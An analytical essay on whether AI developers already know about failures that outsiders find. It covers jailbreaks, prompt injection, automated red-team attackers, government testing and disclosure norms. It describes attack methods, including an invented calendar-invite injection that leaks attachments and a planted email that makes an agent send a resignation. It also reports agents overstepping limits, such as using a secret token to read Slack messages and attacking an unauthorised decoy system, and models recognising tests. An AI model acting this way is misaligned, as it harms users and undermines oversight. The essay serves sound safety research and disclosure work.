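# Would a large AI developer already know about a failure that outside researchers find?

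## What would it mean for a developer to "already know"?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their AI models for failures before and after release. A failure is any behaviour of a model or its safeguards that the developer did not intend or says it wants to prevent. Many people outside the companies look for failures too. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* sorts testers by independence: first-party testers work for the developer, second-party testers work under contract to it, and third-party testers have no contract with it. A third-party tester usually sees little beyond the product. If she gets a model to do something it should refuse, she can't look up whether the developer's staff had already done the same.

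An outside researcher who finds a failure can report it to the developer, publish it, or drop it. Her choice rests partly on a guess about what the developer knows, and the common guess is that a large developer has probably seen the failure already.

*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a software engineer's account of moving into the field, describes a test of whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, became better at deception when it reasoned step by step before answering. The engineer and another trainee ran the test while waiting for a project on a training programme, found that the model improved, and wrote up the result in a day or two. Their mentor, the researcher Owain Evans, asked them not to publish because he feared the result would help people make models more capable. About a year later the engineer felt free to mention it, because Apollo Research had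 by then built an improved version to show at the AI Safety Summit. It seems likely enough that someone at OpenAI had already tried something similar, in which case withholding the result may have done little harm. But the account gives no evidence either way, and showing that someone there had tried something similar would fall well short of showing that OpenAI knew.

There is some reason to think a large developer would already know about a failure that outsiders find. Large developers pay people to do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its failures, and those people can work with versions of the model that the public never uses. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their own systems, particularly once customers use them in settings that nobody considered during development.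 Both claims can be true, because "know" can mean several things.

### The main types of failure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies it as an attack that the system's own user makes through the prompt. The safeguards include the model's training to refuse and, often, a safeguard classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Many jailbreaks work only on a narrow set of requests, but a narrow one can still matter. An alleged cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes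 it as a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, as opposed to making it say one toxic thing once. His team works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models; its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST distinguishes "universal" from "transferable", its word for an attack that also works on models other than the one it was first found on.

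The user is the victim in what NIST calls indirect prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. In the direct form, the user types the overriding instructions.

Other failures happen without an attacker. A model may give bad mental health advice to someone who asked in good faith, or flatter its users, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Some failures have little to do with the model, because an AI product also has logins, databases and third-party code. NIST points out that AI, as software, inherits many weaknesses of the software supply chain.

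The type of a failure affects who inside the company hears about it. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's vulnerability programme defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three, and sends reports of forbidden content to separate channels. So two outsiders with equally serious findings about the same product may report to different teams, and a company can keep orderly records of stolen passwords but poor records of jailbreaks.

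### Kind and instance

A kind is a general type of failure, such as prompt injection, and an instance is one specific working example. Developers can nearly always claim to have known the kind. Davies says that his team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test, so any developer should assume that its next model will be jailbroken too. For prompt injection, Willison (2026) quotes researchers who expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models can perceive roles, meaning distinguish whose words they are reading.

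Knowing only that models can be jailbroken gives an engineer very little to act on. Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew, while the newer one took over seven hours. Both developers could say they knew that models can be jailbroken, but one had left a published method working and the other had made attackers find something harder. The more broadly someone defines a kind of failure, the easier it is to say that the company knew about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques. The techniques were already public, but the working combinations could still have been new to the developers.

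It takes some judgement to decide whether two failures count as the same instance. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, though most reporting forms collect only the model's name. A failure that staff logged on one version may therefore need logging again on the next. One workable test is to count a reworded jailbreak as the same instance if the fix for the old wording also stops the new one. Sometimes it will, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

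Researchers do treat knowledge of the kind as a reason not to report. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, ran 15 automated conversations against three leading models, one for each pairing of a model with a harmful objective, and recorded four jailbreaks. He notified no vendor before publication, on the ground that the strategies that succeeded, such as presenting a request as academic research, were already in the literature and that he had found no new technical vulnerability. Yet he also withheld the exact prompts, because they could help people with bad intentions. The two decisions sit awkwardly together. If the exact wording was worth keeping from attackers, it was probably worth sending to the three developers, who could have checked it against their own records. (With one conversation per pairing, his figures say little about how often the prompts work. That is a further thing the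 developers could have measured.)

A rediscovery occurs when someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found. The best chance of spotting one is in conventional software, where a public catalogue gives each disclosed flaw its own number, called a CVE. Yet the official entries name a finder for fewer than half of the flaws studied in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Even with vendors' advisories, bounty records and researchers' write-ups added, 27 per cent still had no known finder. Longpre and colleagues judge that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind that for conventional software.

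### Five states of knowledge

"The developer knew" can refer to any of the following.

1. Expected: staff know that failures of this kind occur and assume that their own model has some.
2. Seen: at least one person inside has watched this instance happen.
3. Recorded: someone has measured how often it works and how bad the result is, and has written that down where colleagues can find it.
4. Escalated: the people who decide on release have heard about it in a form they could act on.
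5. Settled: the developer has fixed it or has knowingly accepted it.

In an invented example, a company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email and arranges their meetings. The failure is a prompt injection. A stranger sends a meeting invitation containing hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards the customer's private attachments to the stranger.

Before launch, the security team lists prompt injection as a threat. The failure is now expected, though nobody has tried it with an invitation. In March a contractor tries one, sees an attachment leave the test account and mentions it to the person at the next desk. The failure has now been seen, but the contract ends in April. If nothing else happens, the company may soon know only what it knew before launch, that prompt injection is a threat.

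If an engineer instead runs the attack 200 times, gets 31 successes and enters a rate of 15.5 per cent in the company's tracker, the failure is recorded. In practice, developers do part of this measuring on a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for testing both with and without safeguards. Testing without them shows how bad the results could be if an attacker gets past them, and testing with them shows whether they hold. Developers publish some of these measurements in a system card, the document reporting a model's tests and known risks at release.

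The invented company's release meeting gets a single slide on prompt injection. It reports 80 successes in 8,000 attempts, or 1 per cent, across 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each. The 31 successful invitations are included in that accurate total, but nobody at the meeting learns from it that this one route works about one time in six. The failure counts as escalated only when somebody reports the invitation result separately.

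The people at the meeting can then settle the failure in either of two ways. They can order a fix, such as a confirmation step before any attachment goes to a new address. The engineer repeats the 200 attempts and gets no successes. The true success rate could still be up to about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the test doesn't prove that the fix always works. Or they can decide that a confirmation step would annoy customers too much, launch anyway and record who accepted the risk.

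In June, an outsider sends the same invitation, and it works. She cannot tell whether the company never tried it, lost track of the failure when the contractor left, overlooked it in an average, or knowingly accepted it, because the product would behave the same way in each case.

The states also don't have to occur in order. A company can accept the general risk of prompt injection without having seen the invitation. Retraining can remove a failure that nobody noticed or bring back one that someone had fixed.

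A developer may receive a report without anyone there reading it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, so it is uncertain whether anyone at the company had even seen the report. Failures can also persist after they become public. Futurism reported that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University had found a jailbreak technique still working on many leading chatbots more than seven months after its discovery. By then the developers had had time to hear of it, but the test could not show whether they had tried to fix it and failed or had decided to leave it unfixed.

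### Which state matters for what

For an outsider deciding whether to report a failure, the relevant state is "recorded", meaning that someone who could fix the failure has this instance written down. She can rarely find out whether that is so, and has to compare the consequences of each mistake. Reporting something already in the tracker takes up some staff time, while staying silent about something nobody has recorded leaves it in place. "They have probably seen it" is therefore a poor reason to stay quiet, unless reporting would place a heavy burden on her. It might, because a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of qualifying flaws, may demand a promise of secrecy in return. Outsiders also learn little from how bounties treat other people's reports; *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI's programme for not showing which submissions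 it accepted or why.

The question also needs a separate answer for each developer, because a failure that one company has recorded and fixed may be entirely new to another. Flaws often transfer between similar systems, yet Longpre and Appel say that many researchers report to just one company or to none. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

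When to publish a failure depends on whether it is settled, and in particular on whether it is fixed. The norm in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the developer first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay matters because attackers move fast. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of their disclosure. They also surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that the field had not widely adopted coordinated disclosure. If a developer has accepted a failure and plans no fix, an agreed date at least keeps researchers from waiting indefinitely to publish.

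The difference between a kind of failure and a specific instance also matters when deciding what to publish. The test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. A description of the kind of failure will usually pass, but a working instance often won't. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of persona-based jailbreaks, still includes the text of one, partly because such texts already circulate freely among people who trade them. That reason concerns what attackers know and doesn't show whether the developer has the same text on file.

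How much blame a developer deserves depends most on how far up the company the failure was reported. A release committee that read about the invitation and launched anyway made a choice and can be asked to defend it. If one contractor told only one colleague, the company is instead at fault for a bad process. But it would be a mistake to blame developers only for what their decision-makers saw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, since the record might help a plaintiff prove negligence. Counting only written knowledge would reward companies for not writing things down. So a developer in the weakest state, which expected prompt injection but never tried an invitation, also carries some blame and cannot fairly claim to be surprised.

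## How do large developers look for failures in their own models?

Large developers test a model many times before release and keep testing it afterwards. People used to do most of this by hand. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, and has since added automated attacks and tests that combine manual and automated methods. Its system cards and research papers from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to follow its models from training to public use. But these are OpenAI's accounts of its own work, and other developers may work differently.

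### From training to release

Testing starts before most of the developer's own staff can use the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, before anyone could use it internally. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

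Staff also find failures through everyday use. OpenAI mentions that it had noticed its agents communicating with other agents working for the same user. It adds that its published measurements of contact between agents don't cover this behaviour. There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI has recorded how often it happens.

Large developers do most of their routine testing with automated evaluations. Staff give the model a fixed set of prompts, and a second model typically grades the answers. OpenAI builds its harder sets from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so each set partly consists of failures the company already knows about. For its jailbreak set, automated attackers wrote prompts to break older GPT models. OpenAI kept one attacker's prompts out of training and used them for half the set, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training examples.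 In a separate account of its preparations, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presumably has a record of the 8.5 per cent that Astra didn't refuse, and it relies on safeguard classifiers and other defences to deal with similar requests.

Some of the published results are unflattering. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and acts for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent resisted 67 per cent of a hard set of prompt injections designed to make it fetch private data and pass it to an attacker, while an older OpenAI browsing agent had resisted 75 per cent. The test left out the product's other defences, such as filters and requests for confirmation, so the complete product should have done better. Still, anyone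 who got the agent to leak data that summer had found a kind of failure that OpenAI had already measured and published.

OpenAI also tests its models by replaying past tasks. For Astra, it took 54,218 old coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, and had Astra produce that turn while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the four Astra runs that OpenAI described, the user had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

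Expert testers can follow up on an odd answer in a way that a fixed set of prompts can't. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to get dangerous biological help out of the product. They made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. Before release OpenAI either fixed each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, and it doesn't give the number for each outcome. An outsider who later gets one of the allowed answers may believe she has found something the testers missed, when in fact someone at OpenAI has read a similar answer and ruled that it isn't a failure. (The campaign doubled as a test of enforcement. OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic to the staff who ban abusive accounts, and they banned every tester who had been active.)

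The red teaming of Astra's safeguards focused on universal jailbreaks. Staff reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls regression testing. They also tried systematic variations on known attacks and used automated attackers to search for new ones. The known cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on the hacking benchmark OpenAI used. The automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. It doesn't publish how many new jailbreaks it found or describe them, and it keeps a fuller internal report whose details could help attackers. An outsider who later finds a similar jailbreak therefore can't tell from the system card whether OpenAI already knew about it.

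Four private red-teaming firms attacked the same safeguards under arrangements with OpenAI. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and OpenAI asked them to submit full records of their attacks so that staff could reproduce them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI then measured how much it degraded the model's abilities. The firms may still have found lesser failures, which OpenAI may have recorded. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours in 2025, found three vulnerabilities that got past some layers of defence but not all. CAISI and UK AISI also had early access to that product. IEEE Spectrum reports that developers tend to make outside contractors sign nondisclosure agreements, and the public learns the results only in broad terms.

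Developers can learn about failures by giving some customers a model early. According to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI listed feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners among its safety work before GPT-5.5. It is hard to judge how well this tested the model without knowing what the partners did with it. A staged release can serve the same purpose. OpenAI first gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, with its full cyber safeguards in place, and planned to widen access in phases.

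After release, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and hacking, and a slower reasoning model decides which answers to block. A separate monitor checks the reasoning and actions of Astra agents as they work and can pause a conversation. OpenAI doesn't run this monitor on one of its APIs, and for some requests to another, the monitor can't link separate steps into one history.

OpenAI also looks for failures that other people have found. For ChatGPT agent, it set up a process to monitor social media, run a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks and search real traffic for jailbreak attempts. When a jailbreak turns up, staff may reproduce it, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the safeguards and update the tests, which would leave the failure recorded and resolved.

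### The automated attacker for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and it includes an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025 OpenAI announced an update to the agent after an automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections against it. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success in the model's attempts. The steps are roughly as follows, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

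1. The attacker works towards a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email that the user never asked for.
2. While reasoning about the goal, it writes a candidate injection and submits it to a simulator.
3. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and runs the simulation again. It does this several times before committing to a final version.
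5. Training reinforces what worked, so the attacker gets better over many attempts.
6. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that still succeed. Staff also use the records to improve monitoring and the other safeguards around the model.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the planted email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

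The method works largely because of the record returned in the third step. Someone who sees only that an attack failed has to guess why. The agent's reasoning may show that it never read the planted text, or that it read the text and distrusted it, and each problem calls for a different revision. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users, and says that access to it gives its own attacker an advantage over outside attackers.

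OpenAI also says that the attacker came up with strategies that had appeared neither in its human red teaming nor in external reports. If so, OpenAI knew some things about prompt injection that outsiders hadn't told it. But it doesn't say how many new strategies there were, how many external reports it checked, or how different a strategy had to be to count as new. It also doesn't say how many strategies in the external reports the attacker had failed to find, which one would want to know to judge whether an outsider's finding is likely to be a repeat.

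Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they trained a later and larger attacking model, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. In each round, the system picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place where a real attacker could plausibly plant text, such as a single search result. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. It earns nothing if the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering something that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward by both resisting the attack and finishing its original task, which prevents it from succeeding by refusing everything. Both models then learn from the result. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

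OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the same project, compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that were not in its training. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and the humans' attacks succeeded in 13 per cent. Much of GPT-Red's lead may come from being able to practise on the target. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did better once it could query the target.

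OpenAI's figures don't establish that its attacker, GPT-Red, already finds whatever people find. OpenAI reports how many scenarios each side broke, but not how many both broke. Since 84 and 13 add up to less than 100, the two sides could in principle have broken entirely different scenarios. That is very unlikely, but the humans may well have succeeded in a few where GPT-Red failed. Even where both succeeded, they may have used different attacks, and a fix for one would not necessarily stop the other.

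An early version of GPT-Red found a kind of attack that OpenAI describes as novel, in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. It worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, after several rounds of training against attackers like GPT-Red. (Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI used GPT-Red's precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.2, but the summary puts the start at GPT-5.3.) OpenAI clearly knew about this kind of attack and had largely fixed it, but someone who gets it to work on GPT-5.6 Sol may still have found an instance that nobody at OpenAI has seen.

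A developer that uses automated attackers may also have records of failures that no employee has seen. OpenAI built GPT-Red, which wrote attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, partly because people can't produce enough examples by hand. Probably no one read more than a sample of these attacks. Some will have worked, gone into training and stopped working without any employee noticing. If an outsider later reports one of them, staff might find it in their logs even though none of them had read it before.

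### What insiders have and outsiders lack

A developer has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. With them, staff can examine the model's internal activity while it answers, and OpenAI has built safeguard classifiers that check this activity for signs that the model is about to produce harmful output. The weights may matter less for finding attacks. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red only a limited number of queries to each defender, but it often saw the probabilities that the defender assigned to each piece of text, and sometimes the defender's full run.

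Access to hidden reasoning and safeguard designs probably helps an attacker more. Much of OpenAI's red teaming of Astra used the model's reasoning and the internal policies behind the safeguards, and OpenAI says this made jailbreaks easier to find than with the model's responses alone. Outside testers have to infer what the policies prohibit from the model's refusals, and OpenAI may ban their accounts while they do so.

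Staff can also test versions of a model that the public never gets. They can compare versions from different points in training to see when a failure first appears. Helpful-only models are useful for writing attacks as well as for testing. Wallace and colleagues used one as the attacker in one of their experiments. An outsider who asks a public model to write jailbreaks may get a refusal.

Large developers also use a lot of computing power to look for failures. One part of the automated red teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one chip running for about 23 years. That figure covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a scale comparable to some of its largest training runs of that type.

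Outside researchers can't easily buy a substitute for a developer's usage logs, which show what people ask for, how conversations go wrong over many turns, and which jailbreaks people are using. OpenAI builds tests from production conversations and from answers that users flagged as wrong. An outside researcher can run thousands of her own prompts, but they will mostly reflect what she thought of trying.

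The distinction between inside and outside researchers isn't always clear, because developers give some outside testers access to internal material. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, got a helpful-only version of Astra. UK AISI saw policy text and the reasoning of the safeguard monitors for ChatGPT agent. Others get less access. Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

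### What internal testing can miss

Outside testers often have little time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could run tests in volume with the model's reasoning visible for only two of them. OpenAI doesn't explain why the window was so short. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the window was short and because Astra often said in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one.

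A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and more testing of the same sort doesn't solve that. OpenAI's rehearsal with old coding tasks partly addresses the problem because the tasks were real. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, against 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra's improvement was real, though a model can detect a test without its written reasoning showing it.

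A more basic limit is that people write tests for failures they have already thought of. Human red teaming of ChatGPT agent covered two areas, biological risk and prompt injection, and the biology experts scored their attempts against lists based on how OpenAI expected an attacker to proceed. A tester who noticed something odd in another area, such as how the agent handled divorce papers, would have had no obvious place to report it.

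Astra's system card describes a test that OpenAI built only after earlier models had misbehaved severely in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident centred on hard problems from a hacking benchmark. The test uses similar problems and adds a decoy system that the model has no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had picked the hardest problems, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower. But a failure that appears in more than half of runs is easy to detect once someone has written the test, and it seems nobody had written this one before the incident.

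Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a broader version of this complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects how the model interacts with other software, users and institutions. They also argue that it starts too late, because a team that attacks a finished product can no longer ask whether the design was a good idea, and they note that most testing is in English. The first criticism is somewhat weaker now, because OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and counted unauthorised transactions and leaked data as well as bad answers. The criticism about timing still applies to most of the tests described above, which examined a model that OpenAI had already built.

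Developers can also miss a failure because it is rare. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a one in ten chance of seeing it, while a product with ten million conversations a day will produce it about a hundred times daily. Even a large test can leave rare failures undetected. In OpenAI's rehearsal, which covered 54,218 tasks, the monitor gave no run its highest severity rating, which it reserves for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. The true rate of such misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, at 95 per cent confidence. That estimate assumes the monitor never misses a case, and OpenAI warns that monitors can.

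Automated attackers let developers test many more attacks, but someone still has to choose the goals. GPT-Red can try a vast number of ways to steal a password, but it won't discover that a model gives poor advice to grieving people unless someone makes that a goal and works out how to reward it. Automation therefore probably widens the gap between the failures a developer searches for and the rest, and outsiders who look for the first kind will increasingly find ones the developer already knows about.

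A finding can also stay with the team that made it. This could happen at Google, which has separate channels for different kinds of report. OpenAI says that throughout its work with Astra's outside jailbreak testers, it tracked their findings and the fixes, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend. No public evidence shows whether a finding by one OpenAI team reliably reaches the others. Some separation is deliberate, since OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its safeguard classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. This is sensible, but a successful attack on one layer may not help OpenAI improve the other.

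### Comparing OpenAI with other developers

OpenAI's documents cannot show whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta test more or less thoroughly. IEEE Spectrum reports that Google red teams its models against prompt attacks, data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). The magazine's one sentence on this does not specify who did the testing, for how long or with what access, so Google's work cannot be compared with OpenAI's 16 biosafety experts or 200,000 GPU-hours. It is also too little evidence to judge how much Google tests or publishes, and it gives no information about the other three companies.

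Even if all five companies published their scores, the scores would probably be hard to compare. OpenAI warns that scores from its own earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Scores from different companies are likely to be even less comparable.

Astra's results on prompt injection show how much measured safety depends on the test method. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, counted one query at a time. The security company Gray Swan ran a different set of 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts explain part of the gap. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of working, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The rest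 presumably comes from the choice of attacks and the way successes cluster in certain scenarios. Both figures can be accurate, but a company that published only the first would look much safer than one that published only the second.

A shared test avoids some of this. NIST reports that CAISI worked with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several leading developers on a paper about a large public contest in which people attacked AI agents. If every model faces the same attackers under the same rules, readers can at least compare how well the models resist prompt injection, though they still can't tell which of the successful attacks each developer had already found.

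## What have outsiders found that internal testing missed?

The best evidence on this question is a developer's public statement that an outside finding was new, because only the developer can check the finding against its own records. Such statements are rare. More often, a developer says it fixed a problem that outsiders found, without saying whether its staff already knew about it.

### Government testers

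OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI worked with the company in July 2025 and found two "novel security vulnerabilities" in ChatGPT agent. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker control the machines the agent was working with and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

Both were traditional software flaws, and CAISI at first thought them useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The team later got past those protections by adding an agent hijack, a prompt injection that takes control of an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

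OpenAI's post clearly attributes the early misjudgement to CAISI. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarises that post but attributes the misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, probably because the outlet misread it. The difference matters because CyberScoop's version would mean that OpenAI's staff had looked at the flaws and dismissed them before anyone showed how to exploit them.

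OpenAI doesn't say whether "novel" means new to the company or new to everyone. It expected agent hijacks, since it had published the agent's resistance to prompt injection at launch, but it apparently hadn't seen the two software flaws or the chain. The quick repair also suggests it hadn't, because staff would probably have fixed a flaw that serious and that easy to fix if they had already recorded it.

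The earlier testing may have missed the chain because it had a different goal. Before launch, several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff attacked the product with prompt injections, and OpenAI says this work focused on ways to steal data. A tester who used only planted text would have no reason to look for ordinary software flaws, and one who looked only for software flaws would have stopped where CAISI nearly did, with two bugs that seemed harmless. Even the automated attacker that OpenAI later trained for its Atlas browser might not have found this chain, because it searches for text that misleads the agent.

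Early access to ChatGPT agent helped CAISI understand how the product was built, but CAISI carried out its later attacks on the released version. It also used the agent itself to help find the flaws. An outsider with an ordinary account could perhaps have found the same chain of flaws, though probably more slowly.

UK AISI had much deeper access. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it the policy text, the monitors' reasoning, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and helpful-only models. The company also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack one component at a time, and stopped banning their accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week. When UK AISI broke a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it and the testing started again.

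UK AISI's testing of ChatGPT agent produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitors, found both by hand and with automated attacks. Others described configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without any moderation check. In the product's system card, OpenAI counts seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. UK AISI first developed attacks on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards, and the seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all of them.

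OpenAI doesn't say that these failures were new to its staff. It says it changed the product, its enforcement or its classifiers in response to some of the reports, so staff hadn't already resolved those problems. But they may have known about them, since a report can also push a company to fix something already on its list, so the "more than a dozen reports" may not all have been discoveries.

OpenAI also acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without UK AISI's access and expertise. UK AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. By the end of the intensive testing, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account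 before finishing.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against jailbreaks. The testers got past early versions with false annotations, ciphers and harmful text split into harmless-looking pieces. They also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations from the standard detection methods. Anthropic restructured the safeguards rather than just patching this jailbreak. That is decent evidence that the people in charge hadn't known about the underlying weakness, since they would otherwise have had good reason to restructure sooner.

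Anthropic also told the government testers which vulnerabilities it had already documented. Testers with this information can skip the known flaws, so what they report is much more likely to be new. Ordinary outsiders don't have it and may spend a week on a jailbreak the developer already knows about.

### Paid experts and public contests

Outside reports can need a lot of sorting. When biology experts tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, only 16 of their 179 submissions, about 9 per cent, exceeded the company's risk thresholds. The experts themselves thought 69 of the submissions were safe but worth a second look, and 25 of those were complaints that the agent had refused too much. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 16 its staff had seen before, so the figures don't show how often the experts found something new.

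OpenAI then used challenging prompts from the experts' campaign as a test set. The release candidate answered 87.9 per cent of them safely through its training alone, leaving the rest for the other safeguards to catch. If an outsider had later come up with one of the same prompts, OpenAI would already have known about it from the experts' work.

Anthropic opened its classifiers to a larger group after training them on artificial examples, which Claude helped write from a list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests with quite different results.

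The first was a bug bounty on a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype was easier to defend because it refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic didn't consider it practical to deploy.

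Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set the goal at a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His criticism is right for judging what outsiders can find, because the headline result excludes failures that Anthropic would want to prevent, such as a jailbreak that unlocks three questions out of ten. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of partial successes.

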